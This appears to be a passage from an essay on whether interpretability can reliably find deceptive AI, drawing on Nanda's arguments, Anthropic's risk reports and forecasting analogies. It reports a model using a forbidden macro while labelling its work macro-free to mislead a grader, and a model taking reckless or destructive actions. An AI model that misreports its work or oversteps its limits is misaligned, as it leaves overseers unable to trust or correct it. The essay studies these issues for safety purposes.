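Auditors could do better by using faults that arose by accident, such as the language switching in Opus 4.6, because these are closer to the faults a scan is meant to find. But researchers know only about the accidental faults that somebody has noticed, which are probably easier to detect.

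### One safeguard among several

Soon after Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, disputed a common argument that he had once believed. The argument is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing, so interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda accepted that behaviour can mislead, but objected that people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either.

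One of his reasons was that every current method leaves some error. Another was that nobody knows how to prove a negative. Researchers who find no sign of deception cannot be sure they didn't miss it, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of the model. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of high reliability. In the example above, being 99.9% confident that a model has no hidden problem would require a scan that catches 99.6% of them.

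A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hiding in the rest. Another reader replied that the best explanations so far covered perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain. The idea is sound in principle, but it requires a level of understanding that researchers don't have.

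Nanda still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of many imperfect safeguards, since it is likely to fail in different cases from the others. Combining safeguards helps more when their failures overlap less. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a hidden problem, and each check has a 50% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Passing one check lowers that chance to about 12%. Passing a second lowers it to about 6.5% if the checks' errors are independent, but barely changes it if they always miss the same problems.

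For the other safeguards, he suggested asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistent answers, or setting up situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Developers could also edit its written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested. He expected reading a model's written reasoning to be more useful in the near term than interpretability.

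That ranking is now dated because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, as Lindsey reported in December 2026. Nanda's point about proving a negative still holds, and it fits the evidence from natural language autoencoders, which have helped auditors find several faults but have not shown that any model is free of them.

### What developers have committed to

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has avoided the term. It explained in a pilot report covering Claude Opus 4 that it chose "risk report" because it was describing the existing level of risk, while "safety case" might imply an argument that it had reached a level set in advance.

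The arguments in these reports depend partly on what models cannot do. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relies on experience with earlier models, its alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment, which it infers partly from the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's risk reports, the most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight.

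Arguments that a model is incapable of hiding something get weaker as models improve. Once a developer can no longer make them, it has to show that the model is not hiding anything, and interpretability would have to provide more of the evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that by 1 October its alignment assessments would use interpretability alongside other methods, in a way that produces "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (*Previous goals*, 2026). The company had high confidence in the rest of the assessment work but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. It said one risk was that applying these techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release. The goal set no minimum catch rate for the assessments.

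Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability. It said it had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. The company is reconsidering which goals would be most effective for alignment. For now, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) has dated goals for security, policy, investigating misuse and monitoring its own AI development, but none for interpretability. Outsiders therefore can't use the roadmap to check the 2027 goal in Amodei's essay.

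The system cards show the company using interpretability evidence to help explain bad behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods in the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists sparse autoencoder features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. On one training task, the instructions forbade macros (short automated scripts), but Mythos Preview used one and labelled its work macro-free. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which the model had not written anywhere. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of a later card's summary, refers to interpretability analyses when reporting that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

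In 2025, Amodei did not want governments to require scans because it was unclear what companies should have to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. That still seems right as long as nobody can say what result a model would need to pass. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could plant faults that the company's own auditors did not design, which would test how often auditors catch faults better than any test so far.

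### The genome as a guide to dates

A crude way to correct Amodei's forecast is to scale it by the delay in a genome forecast. Around 2000, Francis Collins expected gene therapy to succeed for a few conditions within 10 years, but the first US approval for an inherited disease took 17 years, or 1.7 times as long. Multiplying Amodei's 5 to 10 years by 1.7 gives 8.5 to 17 years from April 2025, or roughly 2034 to 2042.

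The trouble is that other forecasts from the same period give very different answers:

| Forecast from about 2000 | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Amodei's 2030 to 2035 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genome sequence for under $1,000 | 30 years | 14 years | 0.47 | 2028 to 2030 |
| A US law against genetic discrimination | 10 years | 8 years | 0.8 | 2029 to 2033 |
| Gene therapy for a few conditions | 10 years | 17 years | 1.7 | 2034 to 2042 |
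| A complete transformation of therapeutic medicine | 15 to 20 years | More than 26 years so far | None yet | No date |

Almost any date is possible, depending on which row is used. Even within the gene therapy row, the ratio depends on which approval counts. "A few conditions" arguably required the second approval, in 2019, and using that date gives a ratio of 1.9 and a range of 2035 to 2044.

The reasons for the delays matter more than their length. A delivery problem held gene therapy back, but developers of an AI scan do not face it. Sequencing was early because engineers could measure the price of each genome and work to reduce it. Building a scan is like sequencing when researchers can count successes, as they can with planted faults, but more like transforming medicine when the goal is to rule out every kind of fault, including unknown ones.

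The genome record therefore gives some reason to expect that tools for finding particular faults will come well before anyone can show that a model has none. It doesn't help in choosing between specific dates, such as 2030 and 2034.

### If AI agents do the research

The strongest reason to expect an earlier date is that AI systems may do much of the research. Biologists had no such help in 2000. Anthropic considers it plausible, in its roadmap, that as early as the beginning of 2027 its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI.

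The measured effect is smaller so far. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were now too easy to measure further improvement. A lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would exactly cancel the gene therapy ratio and restore Amodei's original range. The correction from history and the correction for automation are about the same size, and nobody knows either well enough to say which is larger.

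The gain also depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If agents do a share $a$ of it $k$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, a wait of $T$ years becomes

$$T\left[(1-a) + \frac{a}{k}\right]$$

With 8 years of work left, agents that did 80% of it ten times as fast would cut the wait to 2.2 years. If they could do only half of it, the wait would be 4.4 years, and even infinitely fast agents could not bring it below 4 years.

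Automation helped Anthropic meet one of its safety goals almost three months early. The company wanted an internal method that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme at finding ways past its filters for biological and chemical weapons. In 24 cases involving biological weapons, its automated system did better than the best human submissions in 23 and equally well in the other. The system took one to two days, compared with weeks or months for people.

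But in that work the system could tell whether an attack had succeeded. Agents looking for a planted motive have a similar signal, so finding faults may become much faster. Agents have no such signal for whether a model has any hidden faults left, and agreement among even a thousand of them is weak evidence if they share a blind spot.

In his 2025 argument, Nanda made an exception for automated research. He felt unable to predict what "lots of AGIs doing AI research" would achieve, and mentioned that they might inspect every feature in a model one by one, which no human team could do. He also thought they would help only if they were sufficiently aligned or under control. Otherwise, a developer would be relying on a model's report about whether models like it can be trusted.

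Automation speeds up AI development as well as interpretability. In 2025, Amodei worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before his scan. If agents double the pace of both fields, the scan comes sooner, but the models it has to examine will be just as advanced. He proposed using export controls on chips to gain a lead of a year or two and spending part of it on interpretability. That policy would make the scan earlier relative to the models, while speeding up both fields equally would not.
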